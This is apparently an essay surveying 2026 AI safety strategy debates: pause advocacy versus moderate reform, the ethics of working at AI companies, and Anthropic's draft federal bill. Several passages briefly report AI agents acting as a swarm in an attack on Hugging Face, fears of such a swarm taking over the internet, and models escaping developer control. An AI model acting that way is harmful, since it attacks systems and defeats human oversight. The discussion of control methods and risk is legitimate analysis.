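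Someone who wants a global pause can also prepare for not getting one. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a fallback in case the race continues. The companies that take safety most seriously would pause together for as long as their lead lasted, and use the time to do safety research with the help of systems just short of superintelligence. Alexander calls this fallback dangerous and still supports working as hard as possible for the global pause. He objects to people who would ruin the fallback for an "infinitesimal" improvement in the chances of a global pause.

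If this argument is right, modest measures will be adopted and will last, while large demands will stall. By late 2025 the evidence was mixed. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the insider approach with reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its Act.

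Independent assessment, the second step in Leicht's plan, made some progress in 2026. In his September essay, Amodei asked the top companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. By November OpenAI had introduced what Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. Meanwhile, Senator Sanders's moratorium on data centres had virtually no chance of becoming law, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

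That is roughly what the moderates predicted, but they do not deserve all the credit. Amodei's essay followed a highly public resignation, and Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, thought Coxon had partly inspired it. Legum also called the essay's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

### Learning

Weber held politicians responsible for the consequences they could foresee, so it matters which kind of work makes people better at foreseeing them. Shlegeris (2025) argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that working for small changes improves this foresight. He calls people who seek costly restrictions on AI "radicals" and people who seek cheap improvements "moderates".

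Shlegeris argues that moderates have more reason to be accurate than radicals because they have to persuade a different audience. A moderate has to persuade company staff, who know a great deal about AI and about their own employers. They notice a bluff or a weak step in an argument and think less of the person who made it, so the moderate has to find better evidence or change his mind. Shlegeris expects such conversations to change his own mind. A radical has to persuade politicians and the public, who mostly know little about AI, engage with it briefly and need something to catch their attention. They rarely notice such mistakes, and careful qualifications make a speech less persuasive.

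Moderates also make specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Shlegeris thinks radicals seldom get this feedback, so people who only pretend to agree can fool them more easily. He admits that moderates have often been fooled this way too.

He agrees, however, that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies, and he thinks working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgement. He also does not consider the advantage a strong reason to believe moderates have the right strategy.

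Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied by citing two forecasts from the circle around Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety work. One gave a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI, and the other put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. He thought the forecasters had drifted towards conclusions that sounded reasonable to their friends. Shlegeris answered that his own argument did not apply to 2020, when hardly anyone was pressing companies for concrete safety changes. In an exchange much like the process Shlegeris was praising, others told Yudkowsky that he had misdescribed one of the reports, and he accepted the correction.

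Two other objections are harder to answer. One commenter said that nearly all the listed benefits would apply even more to a physicist. Moderates may reason well because they have chosen easier questions, like someone who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. It is certainly easier to work out how to get a company to adopt a cheap safeguard than how to change the way the world governs AI. Another commenter pointed out that company staff correct a moderate according to their own view of reality. They will catch a mistake about how a model works, but they may pass on their own assumptions about which constraints are fixed.

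A PauseAI volunteer said the portrayal of activists as radicals did not match his experience. He said a recent PauseAI campaign was about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organisers had considered how its staff would feel. But he admitted that he struggled to have real two-way conversations with people at the leading companies.

If Shlegeris is right, moderates should make fewer errors than radicals and correct them sooner. Nobody measured this in 2026, but two episodes bear on it. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), an advocate of slowing AI down and an advocate of technical safety research exchanged private drafts until neither wanted to revise further, and each convinced the other on many points. This supports what Shlegeris says about informed critics, but it also shows that someone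 who wants a slowdown can find such critics too. In the second episode, knowing about AI did not help a journalist judge the public. Matthew Yglesias had followed AI safety since 2021 and thought little of Coxon's resignation when he first saw it. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026), he blamed his over-familiarity with the subject.

### The dispute over the labels

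Several commenters objected to the words "moderate" and "radical". One could not think of a time when he would be happy to be called a radical, and felt the word tilted the argument against his side. Another said "radical" implies an exaggerated view of the danger. If everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them, few people would call stopping it radical, however much political change that required.

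The proposed replacement terms also caused some confusion. One person suggested "marginalists" and "reformers", using "reformers" for the people who want large changes. Another pointed out that in the political left's old quarrel between reformers and revolutionaries, the reformers are the people who want small changes.

The labels also combine traits that can occur separately. A person can hold alarming beliefs and still choose moderate methods, as one commenter said of his own politics and voting. Another commenter proposed two scales, one for the size of the change sought and one for how much the audience knows. An advocate might seek a very large change from a well-informed audience, for instance by trying to convince Anthropic's leaders that their whole strategy is wrong. Shlegeris's argument about learning concerns the audience, so it would favour that advocate over someone who campaigns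 on television for a minor reporting rule. "Moderate" is still a convenient word for someone who works for small changes, provided it implies nothing about how dangerous they think AI is.

### Credibility

Moderates also fear that officials will stop listening to people whose predictions or demands look extreme, and then to anyone associated with them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argued that expert advocates had persuaded officials to listen, and that protesters could undo this. Most people know little about AI safety, so a protest on the news would shape their idea of it more than any research paper. Opponents would then use the protesters' worst mistakes against everyone in the field, especially where the protesters and the experts shared funders. Leicht reported that senior officials in the Trump administration already tracked AI safety funding and readily dismissed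 much of the input they could link to the main funders.

Leicht also feared for the credibility of ordinary public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposal to suspend state AI laws, and he thought they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. Senators care little about the votes of 5,000 protesters, but they do care if the protesters reveal a much wider public mood. If safety groups had recruited the protesters, the proposal's supporters could have denied that this mood existed.

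The events of 2026 suggest that alarming predictions and extreme demands have different effects. Alarming predictions got attention when they came from the right people. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The heads of rival companies endorsed a slowdown the same week. As Parekh noted, neither the US nor the Chinese government joined them, so the warnings had influenced executives more than governments.

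Demands fared worse. Leicht reported that within hours of the moratorium bill's introduction in March, moderate Democrats including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were attacking it with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". He expected other politicians to do the same, because condemning a pause is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not against growth.

Leicht's warning about funding also proved accurate. After Coxon resigned, social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups spread this story, and says it gained influence with several politicians and the White House.

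But the attacks also targeted moderates. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It objected to the chief executive's support for open borders and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Technical testing is among the most moderate kinds of AI safety work. A modest demand may therefore reassure an official who judges advocates by what they ask for, but it gives little protection from opponents who judge them by their funders and associates.

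### Loss of control

Leicht's main prediction in 2025 was that a popular movement would stop serving the people who had started it. People join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and they measure success by the demand, so changing it feels like betrayal. But AI changes quickly, and useful safety policy has to change with it. He gave two examples of demands that had already become unworkable: a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a threshold of about 10²⁵ computing operations.

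Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Since nobody can count a fall in the risk of extinction, Leicht expected the AI safety movement to drift towards causes that more people feel strongly about, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. He preferred narrow groups that speak for a specific constituency, and praised Encode for combining youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

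In April 2026 Leicht extended the argument to public attention in general in *Seductive Salience*. Once an AI issue becomes prominent, he wrote, the outcome depends more on the economy and the national mood than on the merits of a policy. Prominence helps to block a policy, since musicians in Nashville and people who fear extinction could all oppose the suspension of state laws without agreeing on anything else, but it makes a precise rule harder to write. He therefore wanted to keep frontier safety out of the public eye for a while and let officials negotiate. He admitted that this raised a democratic objection, but answered that elected representatives may first attempt a solution and then let the voters judge it.

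The data centre moratorium closely fits Leicht's prediction. Transformer pointed out that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective" and did not discuss how to reach a treaty. It called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Leicht had also expected such a coalition to give up details like export controls in the final bargaining. A reader of *contra leicht on ai pauses* observed that the bill as introduced did include them. It would stop exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from existential risks and laws protecting workers and the environment. Leicht thought these controls did not solve the problem, because supply chains can move.

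The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September is evidence against the idea of capture. It addresses superintelligence itself and directs officials to seek agreements abroad, so worries about jobs and the environment had not displaced the concern about extinction. But Leicht was right about outdated demands, since the bill's pause uses the same 10²⁵ threshold that he had called unworkable a year earlier.

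Some of the anger about AI also turned violent. In April 2026 someone fired thirteen shots at the home of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). Local anger over data centres has its own causes, and the incident is not evidence that safety campaigners had lost control of anyone.

Grace thinks the worry is overdone. She wrote in November that some people treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god", and that involving it is not very dangerous. Leicht's account partly supports her. He thought Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because the issue fits its wider case against corporations. The September surge likewise began with one researcher's resignation. If attention arrives whether or not safety advocates seek it, staying silent mostly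 lets others decide what the public hears. In that case, Leicht advises giving politicians workable proposals before they need them, which an advocate of a halt could also do.

### Culture

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried about what pause advocacy might do to the advocates. In 2023 he described two futures for the AI safety community, and admitted that he was exaggerating both. In the first, the community has the most knowledge about the newest models. Talented researchers come to it to discuss how the models work, and when the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to staff the new institutions.

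In the second scenario, the community becomes like the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away many experts. Members treat AI progress as wrong in itself, exaggerate the risks of existing models and take despair as proof of seriousness. Ngo thought environmentalists had often blocked valuable work on climate change, such as nuclear power, and that safety advocates might similarly obstruct research on making AI safe. The resulting laws would have many loopholes because the movement would care more about making a statement than about details.

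Ngo had already seen signs of this. Someone had told a friend of his that he was "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem. He thought their money made almost no difference to OpenAI, and that the boycott mostly affected the community's norms. Researchers who avoid the best models also understand them less well.

Critics pointed out that Ngo worked for the company in question, and he added a disclosure. One critic said the story works equally well in reverse, since the technical community might make steady progress but too slowly to matter, and draw more talent into the race, while a mass movement might win laws, treaties and vast research funding. Ngo accepted that his scenarios were meant to convey an intuition. He asked campaigners to think about how their work affects the community's culture, without asking them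 to stop.

Ngo fears that as advocacy grows, more people will reject useful safety work on principle. Alexander reported something like this in October 2026. He wrote that newcomers either had never heard of preparing for a failed pause or suspected a plot by people who wanted to speed AI up, and that older members heaped scorn on the idea. Two days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, called building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong regardless of its results. He also thought that he and Alexander differed less in practice than it first appeared. The kind of moral language Ngo described has clearly become common in this debate. Evidence that it has blocked valuable research is harder to find, and the friendly exchange between Herd and cousin_it happened the same month.

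### Access and influence

Advocates of a halt have a strong reply, which is that moderates may mistake access for influence. A researcher feels effective when an executive answers his emails and invites him to meetings, but the company may adopt only what it would have adopted anyway and cite his involvement as proof that it cares about safety. Friendship makes this harder to notice, because people are reluctant to think that their friends are doing serious harm. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still divided the companies into good and bad, even though all of them were in the same race.

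A commenter asked Shlegeris for concrete successes, and he named AI control, a set of methods for preventing a model from doing serious damage even if it is trying to. He said companies were now researching it and planned to adopt it to some extent, and he cited Google DeepMind's safety plan as evidence. Another commenter doubted that Shlegeris had made a difference, since the idea was obvious and companies would probably have come up with it themselves. But the same commenter added that companies under pressure cut corners and may skip even obvious precautions unless someone outside does the work. Shlegeris agreed that the basic ideas were fairly obvious, but thought that working them out and pressing for them had greatly changed what companies planned to do.

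This is a reasonable answer, and it gives moderates a way to check themselves. Unlike someone who has cordial meetings about safety in general, an advocate who asks for a specific safeguard can find out a year later whether the company installed it. But Shlegeris's examples were mostly research and plans, and he had deliberately asked for things that required little of companies. Success with such requests is weak evidence that companies would agree to a demanding one.

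Leicht offers a different defence, based on bargaining power. He argues that safety advocates, unlike small charities fighting the tobacco industry, have ample funding, good policy ideas and reasonable officials to deal with. He also warns companies that if they refuse every compromise, they will push advocates towards populists who would regulate far more harshly. If he is right, some of the moderates' influence comes from public anger that they did not create and do not want to encourage.

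Amodei's next essay, published on 30 November, showed how far the companies had moved by then. He still favoured a slower pace, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Moderates can treat that as a promise and hold him to it by presenting evidence he would have to take seriously. Lifland answered that a pause should begin as soon as possible to gain time, because he does not think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI with human intentions within a year or two.

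## Working with and inside AI companies

Besides asking AI companies for safeguards, some safety advocates work for them, fund them, advise them, or lobby with them for a law. Anyone who thinks a company may cause a catastrophe needs a good reason to help it. The usual reason is that someone worse would otherwise do the same work. Philosophers were debating this argument decades before AI researchers had to consider it.

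### Dirty hands

In *Political Action* (1973), the American political theorist Michael Walzer described a decent candidate who runs for office to do good. He can win only by promising a dishonest ward boss control of school building contracts for the next four years. Walzer thinks that if the election matters enough, the candidate's supporters should hope he makes the deal. But they want the person who makes it to have scruples about it.

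Walzer concludes that the candidate may be right to make the deal and still be guilty of a wrong. This is the problem of dirty hands. A strong enough reason can override a moral rule without cancelling it. The candidate has still cheated the public and the honest builders, and the good he does in office does not restore what they lost. If he is a good man, he will know that he is guilty.

Walzer was partly answering Weber, whose mature politician takes the blame for his choices. Walzer objected that this happens inwardly, so nobody else can tell real suffering from a pose. He preferred the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who believe they must kill and must then die for it. He thought politicians with dirty hands should also face a public penalty, though he admitted that no authority existed to impose it.

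The philosopher Kai Nielsen rejected this in *There Is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (1996). If every option is bad and the candidate picks the least bad, he has done what he ought to do, and Nielsen saw no sense in adding that he also did wrong. A decent person will feel dreadful about it, but feeling guilty is different from being guilty, and Nielsen thought Walzer had confused the two.

Walzer and Nielsen could give a worried researcher the same advice about a job at an AI company, provided the job is the lesser evil. They would disagree about what she owes afterwards. Nielsen would say she owes nothing more, while Walzer would want her to make a sacrifice that other people can see, such as giving away her shares or testifying against her employer. Giving away her shares is useful even if Nielsen is right about guilt, because it leaves her with one less motive to persuade herself that staying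 is the lesser evil.

### George's job

Also in 1973, the English philosopher Bernard Williams published a case much closer to a job offer from an AI company. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides. If he refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

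Someone who judges acts only by their results must conclude that George should obviously accept. Williams doubted that this was right. Judging only by results makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and it requires him to give up his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans make that useful. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. The same objection applies to Weber's responsible politician, who answers for any evil he fails to resist.

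Williams stipulated that George's colleague knows who would otherwise get the job and how keen that person is, whereas an AI researcher has to guess. George also does good mainly by doing less, since any weapon he fails to develop is a gain. Most safety researchers instead plan to work hard at making the company's product less dangerous, and many of them also want the product to exist. Their argument for taking the job therefore depends on what they would achieve in it as well as on who else would have it.

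### Kinds and degrees of complicity

*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked in humanitarian aid, and the political theorist Robert Goodin, provides a way to compare such roles. It separates people who plan or carry out a wrong together from people who only contribute to someone else's wrong. It also distinguishes several looser connections. A person connives at a wrong by ignoring it when she could have opposed it, condones it by treating it as forgiven, and consorts with a wrongdoer by keeping company with him. The book counts these as complicity only if they contribute to the wrong.

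How much blame a contributor to a wrong deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much the act contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. She is more responsible if she acted freely, knew she was contributing, and knew that what she was contributing to was wrong. Her contribution is greater if it was central and hard to undo. Her act can count as a contribution even if the wrong would probably have happened without her, as long as the act might have turned out to be necessary. The excuse that "someone else would have done it" therefore does not remove complicity, although it may help to justify her contribution.

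Lepora and Goodin think complicity is sometimes justified. In 1994, aid workers fed Rwandan refugees in camps outside the workers' control. The people who had carried out the genocide ran the camps and took part of the aid. The workers who stayed contributed to a wrong, but the refugees still needed the food.

People can be complicit only if there is a wrong. If AI companies are building carefully and with the public's consent, those who help them are not complicit. If the companies are exposing everyone alive to a risk of death above 10 per cent, as Evan Hubinger's estimate implies, and doing so without asking them, the executives who set the strategy are principals in the wrong. A researcher who makes the models more capable contributes to it directly. An alignment researcher contributes less directly if her work makes a dangerous model fit to sell.

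Funders' help to AI companies is hard to undo. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's head joined OpenAI's board. The board seat offered influence for a few years, but the money helped build a company that later attracted far more from investors with no interest in safety.

Advisers usually contribute little to what a company does, but an adviser who learns of a dangerous practice and keeps quiet so that the company will keep inviting her connives at it. Groups that lobby alongside companies, as some environmental groups did over climate law, share a purpose with them on that one bill. Any complicity is hard to see if the bill sets up a testing body, but if it protects the companies from stronger rules, the groups have contributed to whatever the companies then do.

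### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon was a direct contributor. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

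Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of the risk and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. His only defence of the company was that he believed it was "trying its best". Stanciuc took him to be accepting the argument Coxon had rejected, that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worried least. This reading is plausible, though Hubinger did not make that argument himself.

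Hubinger's candour makes him more responsible by Lepora and Goodin's measure, because he cannot claim ignorance. It also meets the standard of honesty that Nate Soares asks of advocates. Few executives in any industry have spoken as candidly about their own product.

In October, Yoshua Bengio addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and that they had real reasons to, since a company gives its staff far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work could conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to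 ship. He rejected the argument that America had to beat China, and each company's belief that it had to beat the others. He wrote that no company and neither country was prepared to build AI safely.

Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded in Montreal to design AI that is safe from the start. He said it lacked time and people, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His recruiting gives him an interest in the answer, but LawZero also offers an alternative to the many people who stay at AI companies because they see no other way to do safety work. Joe Benton had already left Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that tests models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was moving because competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little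 on safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

Scott Alexander opposes a mass departure of safety-minded employees from AI companies. He coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop and safety-minded employees must quit even if the race continues without them. Alexander wants to keep a fallback in case no global pause arrives, and it depends on safety-minded companies being well ahead and having the best possible alignment teams. A mass departure would weaken those teams just before the world needed them.

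Bengio and Alexander both want the race to stop, but they differ over what the leading companies would do if it continued. Alexander's fallback works only if a company that has fought for its lead is willing to use it up on safety research, and only if its researchers know what to do with the few months that gives them. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan makes the second condition look doubtful, though it could equally persuade a good researcher to stay and find one.

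### Who would fill the job

According to the replacement argument, a person worried about AI should take or keep a job at an AI company because someone less careful would otherwise have it. The argument combines a claim about the labour market with claims about what she can do in the job and what her presence does for the company.

One ordinary resignation makes very little difference to the pace of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people at a company do work like Coxon's, one leaves, and the company takes three months to find someone equally good. If progress depends only on the amount of labour, the company loses about half a day of progress. If it hires from a rival, the rival has to fill a vacancy in turn, until someone new enters the field. The industry has then replaced the person who left with that newcomer.

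This supports the claim that one researcher's departure would not stop anything. It also means that her staying does not hold anything back, unless she works more slowly than her replacement would, as George would have, or uses the position to do something her replacement would not. The replacement argument therefore gives a pretraining researcher who works as hard as everyone else little reason to stay. She contributes to the wrong, if it is one, and gets little in exchange.

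Bengio, however, addressed his letter to everyone at once. If 50 of the 200 left together and the company needed a year to replace them, it would lose three months, and probably more if they were its best people. A large departure could therefore slow a company in a way that single departures cannot, but it would also leave the company to people who were less worried. A researcher who considers only her own resignation would miss both effects.

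The zealous rival in Williams's story is less likely to appear for safety posts, because most applicants for alignment research jobs are already worried about AI. If a good researcher leaves, the company may hire someone slightly worse, or it may leave the post empty and lose the work. She has more reason to stay if her skills are rare and the company would struggle to replace her, and less if a hundred similar people have applied.

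### What the insider can change

Employees have clearly failed to change some things. Coxon told Time magazine, in a passage that Bengio quoted, that many colleagues had accepted the race as a given and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. Making their own work safer may prevent some accidents, but it does not affect how fast the company goes.

The best evidence for influence on the speed of AI development is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's resignation. He said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of agents had behaved like a fanatical collective in the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a more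 capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei proposed to "pace" AI development in three steps. First, AI companies would let in outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in evaluators and had begun working with some by November.

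He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment then would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that the models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

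Amodei did not cite the resignation as a reason, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much he was influenced by Coxon, by colleagues who had argued with him for months, or by the attack itself. The step he took alone was also the one that would set a company back least in a race, because evaluators can watch a company without slowing it. Still, evaluators could give outsiders a way to check any later promise to slow down. They also create jobs like Benton's for people who want inside information without working for the company, although the company still decides how much those people see.

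An employee who justifies staying at an AI company by pointing to her influence there could write down what she expects to change within a year and what would make her leave, then show it to someone outside the company. Bengio's account of his own motivated reasoning suggests that she should not trust her memory of what she once found unacceptable.

### The same argument for a whole company

Anthropic's founders applied the replacement argument to their own company, reasoning that if they did not build powerful AI, less careful people would. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer by starting what Amodei calls a race to the top. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this,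 the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This mechanism is real, and it was not available to George, who had no way to improve the other laboratories. But Amodei admits a tension, because a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, and being ahead speeds up the field. George was supposed to help by being less zealous than his rival. Anthropic has become one of the most successful developers, so it can claim the benefit of replacing someone worse only if the improvement in everyone's safety outweighs the extra speed. Amodei believes the company's record shows that it does, and says the company has at times given up revenue and much of its lead. As its chief executive, he is a poor judge of this, as anyone in that position would be.

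Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei wrote. Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because the public did not choose him and cannot remove him.

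### What the insider's presence lends

Worried employees also lend a company their reputation, which helps it recruit. By Amodei's account, many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for responsible practices, and some of them presumably work on making the models more capable. An alignment researcher who never works on the main product may still help attract the people who build it. Her presence also reassures officials, who may assume that a company full of people who fear AI will ask for strong laws.

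Insiders can lend the same authority to the company's opponents. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page for a protest on 20 October, opened its case with statements by Hubinger, Amodei and Sam Altman. It also quoted Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who had been at OpenAI for five years and thought that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". The organisers could say that the people building AI were afraid of it. Such a statement is more persuasive from someone who still works at the company, because it goes against their interest. If employees keep their fears private, only the company benefits from their reputation.

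Anthropic's use of its reputation in Washington became clearer on 16 October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

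Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

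The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

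Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. But he thought parts of the draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. People inside a frontier company know more about these subjects than most legislators, so insiders may have helped with these provisions.

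Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the text turned the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few offices and left out much that the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. He promised to revise the section on preemption so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. But he noted that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse.

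Cimino compared the emergency procedure to existing ones for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also thought that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is prepared to accept. This seems right, and it matters more for Anthropic than for other companies, because a senator who wants stricter rules has to explain why she is asking for more than the company best known for worrying about AI is.

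In December Amodei conceded two of the criticisms, writing that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a finished bill and that the preemption clause was too broad, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report. He denied that the company had given up on strong regulation. He said it would support mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement, and powers to delay or block a dangerous model, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states could exceed. He added that opponents of regulation and safety advocates had both attacked the company's earlier pragmatism over the Californian bills.

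Anthropic's public position had thus become considerably stronger in about seven weeks, during which outside critics had attacked the draft by name. Employees may have pressed for the same changes in private, but they had not stopped the company from circulating the draft. The replacement argument is weakest here, because a careful researcher may well do her job better than whoever would replace her and still have little say over what her employer asks of Congress with the reputation she helps give it.

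## Which compromises are acceptable

Most critics of Anthropic's draft bill wanted Congress to reach some compromise on frontier AI, but objected to the terms of this one. Weber is little help in judging those terms, because he thought a responsible politician might eventually have to refuse further concessions but did not say which concession to refuse. Later philosophers took up that question, and their answers suggest what an advocate should look for in a bill.

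### What each side gives up

In a compromise, each side gives up something it still thinks right, whereas a consensus requires no sacrifice because everyone wants the same result. The political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2013), in *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, call it a common mistake to assume that a compromise requires common ground. They argue that some politicians who praise common ground are in effect denying that they will have to sacrifice anything valuable to their opponents.

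Compromise also differs from changing one's mind, as the philosopher May (2005) explains in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*. If new evidence convinces an advocate of a halt that audits would control the danger, she has corrected her view and loses nothing by supporting an audit law. Another advocate may still think only a halt would be enough, but support the law because too many legislators disagree with her. She has compromised, and she still has every reason to ask for more afterward.

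In *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) adds that both sides have to concede something. He uses the biblical story in which Abraham buys a burial site from Ephron, and supposes that the site is worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, so that any price in between benefits both. If Abraham pays 450, they have a deal, but Ephron has conceded nothing. Margalit reserves the full sense of "compromise" for a price near the middle. By that standard, a company is not offering a compromise if it asks for relief from state laws in return for publishing safety reports it already publishes.

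### Rotten compromises

Margalit would allow nearly all political compromises, including many unjust ones, because refusing them can mean war. He makes an exception for a rotten compromise, which he defines as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime". Systematic cruelty and humiliation are permanent features of such a regime, and humiliation here means treating people as though they were not human. The people who suffer under the agreement usually have no part in making it.

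He sets this high a standard because he thinks moral rules govern how people treat one another simply as fellow humans. In his view, most wrongs break one of these rules, but a regime that treats some people as nonhuman denies the shared humanity on which all the rules are based.

The Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, was rotten in a different way. Margalit imagines a democratic German government asking for the same territory on behalf of the Germans who lived there. Its argument might have been flawed, but an agreement with it would not have been rotten. Munich was rotten because Britain and France signed with Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity. The comparison with Munich does not support those opponents of AI companies who refuse to deal with them on any terms. A company that recklessly endangers everyone does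 a serious wrong, but it is not trying to abolish morality.

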